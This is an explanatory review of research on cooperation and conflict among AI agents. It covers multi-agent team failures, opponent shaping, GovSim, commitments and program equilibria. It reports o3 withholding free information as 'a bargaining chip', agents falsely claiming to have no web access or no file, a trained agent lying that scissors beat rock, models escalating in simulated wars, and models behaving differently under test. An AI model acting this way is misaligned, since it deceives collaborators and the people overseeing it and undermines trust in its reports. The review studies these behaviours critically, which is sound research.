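Agents that can practise together face a different difficulty, called credit assignment. When a group succeeds or fails, each member has to work out how much its own actions contributed. If the two hunters learn only by trial and error, one might try stag on a day when the other is after hare, and get −1.2. That hunter would naturally conclude that hunting stag is a mistake, although the problem was the lack of a partner. If both learn this lesson, they may never try stag on the same day. Hammond and colleagues add that credit assignment gets harder in complex environments, and that agents with different owners may not have trained together at all.

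Developers of language-model teams now face a version of this problem when they read a long record of messages to find which agent went wrong, and at which step. *AgenTracer* (2025) describes a small model trained to do this automatically. Its developers first had to generate their own examples of failure, because the two existing hand-labelled collections held only 200 and 127 cases. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) lists at least ten papers from 2025 and 2026 on tracing or attributing such failures. This work helps people repair a team after it fails, but it doesn't give the agents a better way to learn from one another's mistakes.

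### Why teams of language models fail

Hammond and colleagues predicted that general progress in AI would tend to reduce miscoordination, though they allowed for some risk in the near term. Teams of language-model agents are a good test of this prediction because their members usually work for one owner on one task and can message each other freely.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), the most cited study of these failures, appeared a month after the 2025 report. Cemri, Pan and colleagues examined seven popular software frameworks for building teams of agents. They developed a list of 14 kinds of failure from 150 records of teams at work, and later published a collection of 1,642 labelled records. The frameworks failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks.

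Cemri and colleagues classified 32.3% of the failures as inter-agent misalignment, in which an agent lost track of what another was doing, ignored its input, or withheld information the other needed. The rest came from poor design, such as badly specified roles, and from inadequate checking of results. Only inter-agent misalignment closely matches what the 2025 report calls miscoordination, because a single agent can also misread its instructions or skip a check.

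Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better underlying models will not be enough to fix these failures, contrary to the 2025 report's prediction. Their data come from models of the GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 generation, so they cannot show whether better models would be enough.

Other researchers have asked whether teams of agents do better than simpler systems. *ToMAS* (2026), a pilot test of how well agents keep track of what their teammates know, reviews comparisons in which both had the same budget, and the simpler system generally did better. Asking one model for several answers and keeping the best often matched or beat a team, and adding agents could make results worse. *ToMAS* attributes this more to poor coordination than to the models' abilities, because agents often exchange messages successfully but still fail to combine what each of them knows. Another possible explanation is that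 many of these tasks were not worth dividing.

Discussion can make a team lose information it already has. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting case in which agents criticised each other's estimates until the one with the correct minority view abandoned it. In another case, the agents worked in sequence, and the later ones produced a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. These are single cases, but in both the agents received and understood each other's messages.

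### Free help that agents withhold

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tests agents in a setting with almost no obstacles to cooperation. Ten copies of the same model play for 20 rounds, with 100 pieces of information spread among them. Each agent always has two tasks that require particular pieces, and a public directory lists who holds each piece. Agents can request pieces, send them and submit finished tasks as often as they like, at no cost, and a sender keeps its own copy. Every agent is instructed to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue.

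The obvious best strategy is to ask for everything you need, send whatever others ask for, and hand in tasks as soon as they are complete. A simple program that does this finishes about 204 tasks. The table gives each model's result as a percentage of that number. To find out where the models went wrong, Yadav and colleagues also ran versions in which the program made all the requests, so the models mainly had to reply, and versions in which it answered all the requests, so the models only had to ask and hand in tasks.

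| Model | Normal runs | Program makes the requests | Program sends the replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

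OpenAI's o3 did much worse than o3-mini, its smaller and weaker relative. It could clearly handle the task, since it reached 95% when the program sent the replies, but it withheld information when it had to reply itself. Of the private notes o3 wrote before acting, 39% contained plans to withhold information or use it as leverage, and one described a piece of information as "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote no such notes. Yadav and colleagues accept that such notes may justify a choice after the fact rather than cause it, but here they fit the behaviour.

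Withholding explains o3-mini's results less well, because the model answered 95% of requests in normal runs. Its performance still fell sharply when the program made the requests, and the number of automatic requests may have overwhelmed it.

Yadav and colleagues found almost no correlation across the eight models between general ability, measured by users' ratings in a public comparison of chatbots, and performance in the game. Eight models are too few to rule out a moderate link, but the result shows that a stronger model can do far worse than a weaker one when the task requires only sharing.

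The agents had the same instructions, but each earned revenue only from the tasks it handed in and none from sending information. An agent that bargains over free information is acting as if its own revenue were the goal. By the 2025 report's definitions, such agents have partly different goals, so their failure would count as conflict rather than miscoordination. Giving agents the same instructions evidently does not guarantee that they pursue the same goal, and the 2025 report's remark that AI agents "can more easily be given precisely the same goal" than people now looks too optimistic.

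Spelling out the three steps of the best strategy nearly doubled the output of o3 and GPT-5-mini. Giving the sender a bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece it sent almost tripled o3's output. Even then, o3 finished only about 100 of the 204 possible tasks.

### Agents that don't ask and don't check

The models in that game date from 2025. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer ones, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6, in more than 2,500 runs. Each agent worked in its own closed computing environment, with documents and access rights that the others could not see. In 374 of the 488 scenarios, the agents' interests were aligned. They prepared legal documents, resolved customer complaints, answered questions about recent events or handled requests for company data.

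In the legal scenarios, a lead agent had to produce a document with the help of specialists who held some of the files and were all listed in a directory it could search. Whether it contacted anyone depended mainly on how the task was worded. The lead agent usually wrote to the colleague who had a missing file if the instructions named that colleague, but otherwise it often contacted nobody and drafted the document without the missing file. One agent working on an antitrust case reported that it had not received an expert's report, but it had never asked the colleague who had it.

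Asking did not always help. Lead agents often submitted their work before the replies came in, and did so more often in larger teams. One agent announced that it had no web access because its browser tool was switched off, although it could have fetched pages with a short script. Its teammates believed it and stopped trying to reach the web.

Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent checked another agent's factual claim against its source. Agents sometimes repeated a calculation, but they took statements about files, records and access rights on trust. Errors became apparent when the system forced a comparison, for example by automatically measuring the difference between two results. When agents share a goal, a false claim is usually an honest mistake, but it can still spread through a larger network if no agent checks it.

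A developer who looks only at the finished work may miss these failures. In the legal scenarios, longer documents tended to score higher even when the lead agent had ignored its specialists. Replacing the lead agent changed the scores considerably, while replacing the specialists raised them about as often as it lowered them.

The scenarios deliberately put essential information in different hands, so they are weak evidence of how often such failures happen in ordinary use. Shekkizhar and colleagues acknowledge this and add that each model ran in software designed for it, which makes it hard to tell a weakness of the model from a weakness of the software. The failures still matter for the 2025 prediction because they occurred even though the agents could write fluent messages and had a list of colleagues to send them to.

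### What a common message format can fix

Industry has meanwhile agreed on common formats. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in late 2024, standardises how a model connects to outside tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), a Linux Foundation project since 2025, standardises how agents find one another and exchange messages. Both save developers from writing new code for every pair of systems. Like the divers' signs, they are a form of common ground, and they provide part of what the 2020 agenda proposed.

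Communication protocols such as A2A do little about the failures described above. Cemri and colleagues observed that agents misunderstood or ignored each other even within a single framework, where they already exchanged messages in ordinary language without technical trouble. Shekkizhar and colleagues replaced A2A with a plain relay that passed messages from one agent to the other, and found no systematic difference in the results.

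A message format lets agents ask each other questions, but it doesn't ensure that they ask or reconcile their records when those conflict. Shekkizhar and colleagues propose adding fixed fields to the messages that state what an agent can do, where a fact came from and who may see it. The receiving agent, or a program between the two agents, could then check these fields automatically, provided it can also verify who sent the message.

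### The 2025 prediction so far

Much of the 2020 agenda's discussion of communication concerned agents' lack of a shared language, an obstacle that general progress in AI has since removed. That progress has not reliably produced agents that notice when they need help from another agent, wait for the answer and check it. None of these studies gave the same team task to successive generations of models, so it is unclear whether these behaviors are improving slowly or not at all.

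Agents wrote to the right colleague once the task named that colleague, and several models shared much more once the instructions spelled out three steps. The agents therefore have much of the ability but don't use it unprompted. Developers may be able to train this habit without waiting for more capable models. The prediction would then come true for a different reason from the one Hammond and colleagues gave.

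Until then, developers can write the division of labour into the agents' instructions, but this works best when they know the team's members in advance. When Shekkizhar and colleagues let new specialists join a team that handled data requests, agents that had been sending their questions to the right teammate often stopped doing so.

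## Failures among agents whose goals differ

Agents that act for different owners usually have partly different goals, so they can fail to cooperate even when they understand each other perfectly. Hammond and colleagues call such a failure conflict when it leaves the agents off the Pareto frontier. Examples include a lawsuit that costs both sides more than a settlement would have, a war, and a contest between countries to attract business by loosening their laws.

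### Why more capable agents may conflict more

Hammond and colleagues argue that conflict may get worse as AI improves, because AI could let people act on selfish incentives that effort, law or custom previously restrained. For example, few people book a table at every restaurant in town and cancel all but one at the last minute, because phoning around is tedious. An AI assistant could do it in minutes. The diner would be free to decide late, but if many diners did the same, restaurants would sit half empty while other customers were turned away. In a more serious example, assistants that keep moving their owners' savings to whichever bank pays the most could set off a run on deposits.

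The argument depends on what agents use their abilities for. A more capable agent is better at taking advantage of others, but it may also be better at finding a deal that both sides prefer.

In 2020 Dafoe and colleagues urged AI researchers to move from zero-sum games to social dilemmas, in which each agent's incentives conflict with the good of the group. AI papers had cited work on pure conflict unusually often. Dafoe and colleagues still saw value in the older work, since an algorithm developed for poker later improved results in mixed-motive games.

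Researchers have since tried to make agents cooperate by letting them pay each other, teaching them to influence how other agents learn, and changing their goals. Hammond and colleagues doubt that methods requiring every agent to use the same learning algorithm will help, because rival companies will build the agents independently.

### Paying other agents to cooperate

Suppose each of the two delivery companies pays 0.6 for a day's traffic data from the other. If both send, the payments cancel out and each gets 1, as before. If only one sends, it gets −0.5 + 0.6 = 0.1, and the company that withholds gets 1.5 − 0.6 = 0.9. Each company is now better off by 0.1 if it sends, whatever the other does. Any payment above 0.5 makes sending the better choice, and any payment below 1.5 leaves the buyer better off than having no data.

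In research on "peer incentivisation", agents learn to make such payments themselves. Each agent can give some of its reward to another, and it learns which transfers lead the other to act in ways that raise the giver's return. In a related approach, a planner learns which payments or penalties make a whole population cooperate. Both approaches need a currency that the agents value and a way to observe who did what. Promises to pay must also be binding, since a company that already has the data gains by not paying.

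A simple form of payment for sharing information works with language models. In Yadav and colleagues' information-sharing game, a small bonus for senders made o3 far more productive. However, the experimenters set that bonus, and the agents didn't work out for themselves that paying one another would help.

### Shaping what another agent learns

Opponent shaping can work without payments. An agent that learns from experience changes its behaviour in response to how others treat it, so another agent can take that change into account when choosing its own actions. The standard method comes from *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (LOLA, 2017), by Jakob Foerster and colleagues. Foerster was later a major contributor to the 2025 report.

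Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the adjustable numbers that determine how two agents behave, and let V₁ and V₂ be their expected returns. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ in whatever direction increases V₁(θ₁, θ₂), and treats θ₂ as fixed. A LOLA agent instead increases

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η ∂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)/∂θ₂.

Here Δθ₂ is the second agent's next step to improve its own return, and η is its learning rate. This step depends on θ₁, so the first agent can influence it.

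In the delivery example, suppose company B sends its data each day with probability *y*. If B sent data the day before, company A sends its own with probability *r*. Otherwise A sends nothing. Over time, A sends on a fraction *ry* of days. Sending costs the sender 0.5 and gives the receiver 1.5, so the average daily payoffs are 1.5*y* − 0.5*ry* for A and 1.5*ry* − 0.5*y* for B.

If A is an ordinary learner, it treats *y* as fixed. Raising *r* changes A's payoff at a rate of −0.5*y*, so A returns the favour less and less often. B's payoff changes with *y* at a rate of 1.5*r* − 0.5, which is positive only if *r* is above one third. Once *r* falls below that level, B learns to stop sending, and both end up with nothing.

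A LOLA agent in A's position takes B's next step into account. If *r* and *y* are both 0.5 and η is 0.4, B is about to raise *y* to 0.6. The slope of A's payoff with B's step included is +0.45, whereas the ordinary learner's slope is −0.25. A therefore reciprocates more, because this teaches B to send more.

*Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) recounts that two LOLA agents learn a strategy close to tit-for-tat in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. But each agent wrongly assumes that the other is an ordinary learner. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in return. LOLA also needs a lot of computation for large models, because the amount grows with the square of the number of parameters.

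Later methods avoided some of these problems, but Hammond and colleagues found in February 2025 that all work on peer incentives and opponent shaping was still limited to fairly simple learning agents. They saw no "real transfer" to language-model agents or real-world uses.

### Opponent shaping reaches language models

That changed within a year. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained two copies of a small Google model, gemma-2-2b, to play repeated games against each other. One copy was an ordinary learner that updated after every 20 rounds. The other, the "shaper", updated only after 100 rounds, after seeing its partner change five times. The shaper could also see a running count of past outcomes. It learned from experience how its partner would change, so it didn't need to calculate the partner's learning step as LOLA does.

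In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two ordinary learners ended up defecting and earned 1 each per round. When a shaper replaced one of them, the shaper earned 3.96 and its partner 0.10. Early in training, the shaper cooperated just often enough to keep its partner cooperating. It then slowly cut back until it almost never cooperated, while its partner continued to cooperate.

The same method can also help both sides. In the Stag Hunt, 90% of runs between ordinary learners ended with both hunting hare, and the learners earned 1.30 on average. With a shaper, both agents earned 3.96. To get mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Garcia Segura and colleagues had to change the shaper's payoffs so that it preferred this outcome to exploiting its partner. Rewarding it for the sum of both payoffs wasn't enough, because at equilibrium the shaper then cooperated while its partner defected. Agents can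 therefore use opponent shaping to exploit or to cooperate, depending on their goals.

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, looked for a training method that makes agents cooperate without letting others exploit them. They first applied ordinary reinforcement learning to several families of language models. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, all the models cooperated to some extent at the start but became greedy as training went on. Each agent learned to increase its own reward, although nobody had told it to be greedy.

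Piche and colleagues then adapted an opponent-shaping method called Advantage Alignment. An action's "advantage" is how much better it turned out than the agent's usual result in that situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens actions in proportion to the agent's own advantage, A₁. Advantage Alignment uses this quantity for the action at time *t*:

A₁(*t*) + βγ A₂(*t*) × Σ γ^(*t*−*k*) A₁(*k*), summed over all earlier times *k*.

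A₂ is the other agent's advantage, β sets the weight of the added term, and γ, a number below 1, makes recent rounds count for more. With this term, the first agent learns to reward good treatment and punish bad treatment. If recent rounds have gone well for it, the sum is positive and training strengthens actions that help the other agent, while if they have gone badly, the sum is negative and training strengthens actions that hurt the other agent.

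The hardest test was a game called Trust-and-Split. In each round, two players divide ten coins, which are worth 10 each to one player and 1 each to the other. Each player sees half of the information that determines who values them more. They exchange messages and then simultaneously state how many coins they want. If both ask for everything, each gets five coins, worth 50 or 5, for an average of 27.5 over many rounds. If both tell the truth and leave all the coins to whoever values them more, each averages 50. The table shows average rewards for agents built on Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model. Piche and colleagues trained the "cooperative" agents to maximise the two players' combined reward.

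| First agent | Second agent | First earns | Second earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperative | Cooperative | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperative | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Cooperative | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Agents trained to maximise only the total reward do best when paired with each other, but they do worst against a greedy partner. Advantage Alignment agents give up some of the joint gain but are hard to exploit. An agent trained to maximise its own reward against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate. An agent trained the same way against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model set to low reasoning effort, learned to exploit it, sometimes by falsely insisting that scissors beat rock.

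The method is still fragile. Two of the eight Advantage Alignment training runs ended in greedy behaviour, and all three attempts with another model, Olmo3, broke down into malformed text. Training also requires access to the other agent's rewards, which a rival company is unlikely to share, though the agent doesn't need them once trained.

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) may offer a simpler route to cooperation. The study trained small sequence models, which are not language models, on 100-round Prisoner's Dilemmas. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against a randomly chosen fixed strategy, and had to work out from play which kind of opponent it faced. Under these conditions, ordinary reinforcement learning led to cooperation. Agents ended up defecting when they were told who they were facing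 or played only against one other learner.

Weis and colleagues traced this to a sequence of effects. Varied opponents teach an agent to adapt during a game, and an agent that adapts can be extorted, because another agent can make cooperation the adapting agent's best reply. When two agents that have learned to extort play each other, each pushes the other towards cooperation. The same might happen with language models, since they also adapt within a conversation and train on varied material, but this experiment doesn't test that.

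The 2025 report's assessment of transfer to language models is therefore out of date for opponent shaping, but only for small models in two-player games. None of these experiments took place in a real market or on a real platform, so the report's assessment of real-world uses still stands.

### Building in a dislike of inequality

Designers can also change an agent's preferences, for example by making it give more weight to future rewards. This has the same effect as a higher chance of meeting again, and can make tit-for-tat an equilibrium.

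Aversion to inequality changes the payoffs. In the usual formula, an agent subtracts α times the gap from its own payoff when it is behind, and β times the gap when it is ahead. In the delivery example, a company that withholds data from a cooperating partner gets 1.5 while the partner gets −0.5. The gap is 2, so withholding is now worth 1.5 − 2β. Sending is worth 1, so a company with β above 0.25 will not exploit a partner that cooperates.

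But mutual defection remains an equilibrium, because a company that sends data to a partner that doesn't will get −0.5 − 2α, which is worse than the 0 it would get by also withholding its data. Inequality aversion turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into something like a Stag Hunt, in which both companies are happy to cooperate if each trusts the other to do so.

Copies of the same model might also cooperate because of "evidential reasoning", which Hammond and colleagues discuss and in which an agent treats its own choice as evidence of what a similar agent will choose. If a delivery agent thinks its copy will make the same choice with probability *q*, cooperating is worth *q* − 0.5(1 − *q*) and defecting is worth 1.5(1 − *q*), so cooperating is at least as good if *q* is two thirds or more. Many decision theorists reject this reasoning because one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's, so defecting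 gives a higher payoff whatever the copy does.

Agents' cooperative dispositions are hard to rely on. A company whose agent dislikes inequality will do worse against one whose agent doesn't, as the cooperative agents in Trust-and-Split did, so the company may well replace its agent. Piche and colleagues also show that further training for profit can remove a model's initial tendency to cooperate.

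### Sharing a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), which the Cooperative AI Foundation helped to fund, presents GovSim, the best-known test of cooperation among language models. Five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately decide how much to catch, learn what the others caught, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit. If fewer than five tons are left, the population collapses.

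If the lake holds *h* tons and the agents catch *x* in total, next month's stock is 2(*h* − *x*), up to the limit. The stock doesn't shrink as long as *x* is at most *h*/2. A full lake can therefore supply 50 tons a month, or 10 per agent.

If each agent takes 12 tons instead, the first month's catch of 60 tons leaves 40, which double to 80. The second month's catch leaves 20, which double to 40. In the third month the agents take those 40 tons and empty the lake. Each has then caught 32 tons in total, whereas catching 10 tons a month for the full year would have given each 120.

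Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on this scenario and on two others with the same arithmetic, in which shepherds share a pasture and factories pollute a river. GPT-4o kept the resource going for 12 months in 53.3% of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus at 46.7% and GPT-4-turbo at 40%. Most of the others exhausted the resource within about two months.

GPT-4o's survival rate fell to 33.3% when a newcomer told to maximise its own profit joined a group of four after three months. Each condition had 15 runs, so the drop amounts to only three runs. In some runs the newcomer first took a large catch, then cut back after the others talked to it. Discussion also helped groups without a newcomer, since agents that couldn't talk overused the resource by 22% more.

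Adding one sentence made a larger difference, extending survival by four months on average. The sentence told the agents that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. Piatti and colleagues present it as a form of moral reasoning in which people ask what would happen if everybody acted the same way. But it also gave the agents the safe limit, so they may have done better partly because they no longer had to calculate it.

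Later results depend heavily on the rules of the game. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), groups of GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 agents all preserved a shared pool of money for 12 rounds in every run. GPT-4o had failed in nearly half its runs of an older game, GovSim, so GPT-5's perfect score in the newer game doesn't show that it would succeed in GovSim.

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight newer models on the GovSim lake, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each of the five agents now needed seven units of fish per round to survive. In the easiest version, the lake could supply 50 units per round and the agents needed only 35, but all five lasted the full 12 rounds in only 52.5% of runs. When the agents could vote on binding rules, the rate was 75%, though the gain was not statistically significant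 after correcting for multiple comparisons.

In the harshest version the lake could eventually supply only 28 units per round. The agents nearly always failed there, with or without rules.

### Generations of agents and simulated nations

GovSim follows one group over a single year. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) studied whether cooperation can develop over generations. Hughes also co-wrote the 2020 agenda. Their agents played the Donor Game, in which one agent decides how much to give to another, and the recipient gets twice that amount. Donors never gain immediately from giving, but an agent can see how its partner treated others and can reward generosity. The most successful agents survived into the next generation, and new agents could learn from their strategies.

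Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents earned far more than groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents, which did better than groups of GPT-4o agents. When agents could also pay to punish others, only the Claude groups benefited. Hammond and colleagues titled their case study on this subject "Cooperation Fails to Culturally Evolve among LLM Agents", which is too sweeping given the Claude result. The three models date from 2024. Each group contained copies of only one model, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen in a mixed population.

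Rivera and colleagues (2024) studied a setting with much higher stakes, in which AI agents controlled eight simulated nations. They tested five off-the-shelf language models. According to Hammond and colleagues, all five escalated in some form, even from neutral starting conditions and when peaceful options were available. Arms races developed quickly. Other studies that Hammond and colleagues cite found that language models often respond more aggressively than people in military simulations.

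These results justify keeping such models away from military decisions, but they don't show why the models escalated. A model might misjudge how others will respond to an arms build-up, prefer to be strong, or imitate the many stories in its training data about crises that end in war. The five models tested are also several generations old.

The Concordia contest at NeurIPS 2024 used a wider range of situations, from negotiation to collective action, to test whether agents could cooperate in settings they hadn't seen before. In *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, Smith and colleagues (2025) found the agents especially weak when they had to persuade others or enforce a norm.

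### Unable or unwilling

An agent that overfishes a lake may not understand that it is depleting the fish, or it may understand and want them anyway. One way to tell is to give the agent information without changing its goals. If it then cooperates, it probably lacked the ability to cooperate before. If only changing its goals or rewards helps, the problem is its disposition.

Much of the 2024 models' failure in GovSim came from a lack of ability. Piatti and colleagues tested each model on separate skills, such as choosing a sustainable catch when acting alone. Even the best models did this at most 30% of the time, and scores on this test accounted for 92% of the variation in how long groups survived. Strong models tend to do well at many things, so this doesn't prove that one skill was decisive. But the effect of the added sentence about the safe limit supports the same explanation.

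Newer agents still benefit from being told how to reason. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran GovSim without communication and compared two sets of instructions. The first told agents to predict what the others would do and respond. The second told them to work out a sensible division of the work from the situation and their own assigned role. Total gain was 207 with the first set and 400 with the second. Copies of one model tend to make the same choice at the same time, and the second set gives them a way to take different parts of a shared plan.

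In other experiments, the agents clearly understood the situation and chose not to cooperate. In Trust-and-Split, agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning truthfully shared their private information, so they had the knowledge and communication they needed to cooperate, but they still demanded all the coins. Yadav and colleagues similarly found that o3 withheld information it could have shared without losing anything.

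Rehm comes closest to separating the two explanations. In 5,760 separate votes, agents decided whether to pass a law that would permanently remove one named member from the fishing group. The experiment varied a short note attached to the ballot. Notes explaining the shortage of fish or stating that the rules allowed removal had little effect, but notes about what the agent should want had a very large effect. When the lake could not feed everyone, agents accepted their own removal in 34% of votes without a note, 91% with a note about duty to the community, and 2.5% with a note telling them to pursue their own interest.

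The agents evidently understood the problem, but one sentence was enough to change how they responded to it. This makes it hard to say that a model has a cooperative disposition, since its behaviour may depend on its owner's instructions. An owner who wants a ruthless agent may be able to get one through instructions alone, without training.

### What extra reasoning does

Public goods games give some support to the claim that more capable agents may conflict more. Suppose four players have 10 coins each and can put any number into a pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally among them. Each coin a player puts in returns only half a coin to that player, so a player always earns the most by keeping everything. If all four keep their coins, each ends up with 10, but if all four contribute everything, each gets 20. A player who keeps everything while the other three contribute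 everything gets 25.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reported in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) that models trained to reason at length before answering tend to free-ride in such games. This may be because a model that analyses the payoffs carefully is better at finding the choice that benefits itself.

GovSim gave the opposite result in 2024, with the strongest models preserving the lake best. A selfish agent that plans ahead has a reason not to overfish, because it would soon suffer from the depleted lake too, but it has no such reason to contribute in a public goods game played once.

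Rehm found that extra reasoning also helped when the lake could not feed everyone. The share of groups that lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving rose from 2.5% to 27.5% (11 of 40 runs), but all 11 groups survived by voting to remove some of their members. A reserve of 100 units that the agents could vote to distribute also led to 11 successes, though in ten of those all five members remained at the end.

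## Commitments, trust and institutions for AI agents

Two delivery companies in a Prisoner's Dilemma can know every payoff and understand each other perfectly, yet still withhold their traffic data because neither can commit to sharing it. A commitment helps only if it is credible, by which Hammond and colleagues mean that others believe the agent will follow through.

### What makes a promise believable

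Suppose company A promises to send its data if and only if company B does. If B believes the promise, B's best reply is to send its data. But once B's data has arrived, A gets 1 by keeping the promise and 1.5 by breaking it. B can work this out in advance, so a promise that A is free to break doesn't change B's decision.

The prospect of future business can make the promise credible. Suppose the companies face the same choice every day without end, and each values tomorrow's payoff at δ times today's. Both threaten never to send again after a single betrayal. Keeping the promise then earns 1/(1 − δ) in total and breaking it earns 1.5, the same sums as for tit-for-tat, so δ must again be at least one third. The threat is believable because once both have stopped sending, neither gains by starting again alone.

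However, permanent punishment is far less forgiving than tit-for-tat. If a technical fault makes an agent appear to betray its partner on one day in a hundred, cooperation lasts 100 days on average and then ends for good.

Repeated interaction may also support cooperation less well among AI agents than among companies. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) point out that people can start and delete agents at will, so an agent may lack the stable reputation that long-term cooperation needs. An agent that expects to be deleted before the next interaction has a δ of zero, unless it cares what happens to its owner afterwards.

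### The commitment devices of the 2020 agenda

Dafoe and colleagues sorted commitments in two ways. An agent can make a unilateral commitment alone, while a multilateral one, such as a legal contract, takes effect only if several parties agree. A commitment can also be unconditional or depend on what others do.

Unilateral unconditional commitments, such as a large firm adopting a technical standard before its competitors, are the easiest to make. Unilateral conditional commitments, which can solve the Prisoner's Dilemma, are harder to construct. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of a compact among US states, in which each state pledges its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote once enough others make the same pledge.

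They also describe four kinds of device that can make a commitment hold:

- Reputation: a good record is valuable, so an agent that could lose it has a reason to keep its word even with a partner it will never meet again.
- Delegation: the parties hand the decision to a third party they trust.
- Contracts: a court, or a program that carries out the agreed terms automatically, penalises whoever breaks the agreement.
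- Hardware: secure chips and tamper-proof records let others check what a machine did. Sensor recordings from a self-driving car, for example, could show who caused an accident.

Delegation solves the delivery companies' problem if the third party, called a mediator, announces its plan in advance. Suppose it will send data for both companies if both delegate, and withhold data for any company that delegates alone. If B delegates, A gets 1 by delegating too and at most 0 by acting for itself. If B withholds its data without delegating, A gets 0 by delegating and can't do better on its own. If B sends its data without delegating, A gets 1.5 by either delegating or withholding. Delegating is therefore never worse than acting alone, and if both companies delegate, each gets 1.

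### Programs that read each other's code

A software agent can in principle read another agent's code before deciding what to do, an option that people lack. In a "program game", each player submits a program, which receives the other player's code as input and chooses an action. A program equilibrium is a set of programs in which no player gains by submitting a different one.

The simplest cooperative program for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. Two copies cooperate, and a player who submits anything else against it gets a payoff of at most 0. But *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) calls such equilibria "extremely fragile". If two companies write the same idea in slightly different code, their programs defect against each other.

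A more robust program runs its opponent instead of comparing text. It cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its action. Without this small probability, two such programs would simulate each other forever. If ε is 0.05, the chain of simulations contains 20 programs on average. The last program cooperates and each earlier one copies the next, so both players cooperate with certainty.

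Now suppose one delivery company submits this program and the other submits a program that sends data with probability *p*. The first company then sends with probability ε + (1 − ε)*p*. Receiving data is worth 1.5 and sending it costs 0.5, so the second company earns

1.5[ε + (1 − ε)*p*] − 0.5*p* = 1.5ε + (1 − 1.5ε)*p*.

This rises with *p* as long as ε is below two thirds. With ε at 0.05, a program that never sends earns 0.075 and one that always sends earns 1. The second company therefore does best by cooperating, even though the game is played only once.

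Another approach is for a program to cooperate only if it can prove mathematically that the other will. Oesterheld (2022) showed in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that such a program and the simulating one cooperate with each other. This matters because rival companies are unlikely to choose the same design. But proofs are hard to obtain if the other program is a large neural network, whereas simulation only requires running it.

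Simulation is harder with three players, because each program has two others to simulate and the number of simulations can grow without limit. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs access to the same random numbers, which they use to agree on when to stop. *Conditional Recall* (2025), a study of commitment in bargaining, adds that these methods can fail if a player can hide part of its code or change it after the inspection. A language model might also notice that it is in a simulation, cooperate there and defect afterwards. *Institutional AI* points out that models can behave differently in tests than in real use.

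### How the same ability supports threats

The delivery companies show how close promises are to threats, as Dafoe and colleagues warned in 2020. Suppose A can bind itself, without asking B, to send its data on 40% of days if B sends its data every day, and never to send it otherwise. B gets 1.5 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.1 by giving in and at most 0 by refusing, so it gives in. A then earns 1.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.3, more than the 1 it would get from fair cooperation.

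This can still happen when programs can read each other's code. According to a theorem by the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz, a program equilibrium can produce any combination of payoffs that the players can reach by choosing independently, as long as each gets at least what it could secure against hostile opponents. In this game that minimum is 0, so a program equilibrium can produce the split of 1.3 and 0.1 as well as the equal one. Being able to make commitments therefore doesn't determine how the players share the gain.

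In the 2025 report, Hammond and colleagues give more serious examples of how commitments can cause harm. Ransomware works better if the attacker can credibly commit to restoring the victim's files after payment. States with AI-controlled weapons might make more threats if they could attach complicated demands to them. An agent could also use a commitment to shift risks or burdens onto others.

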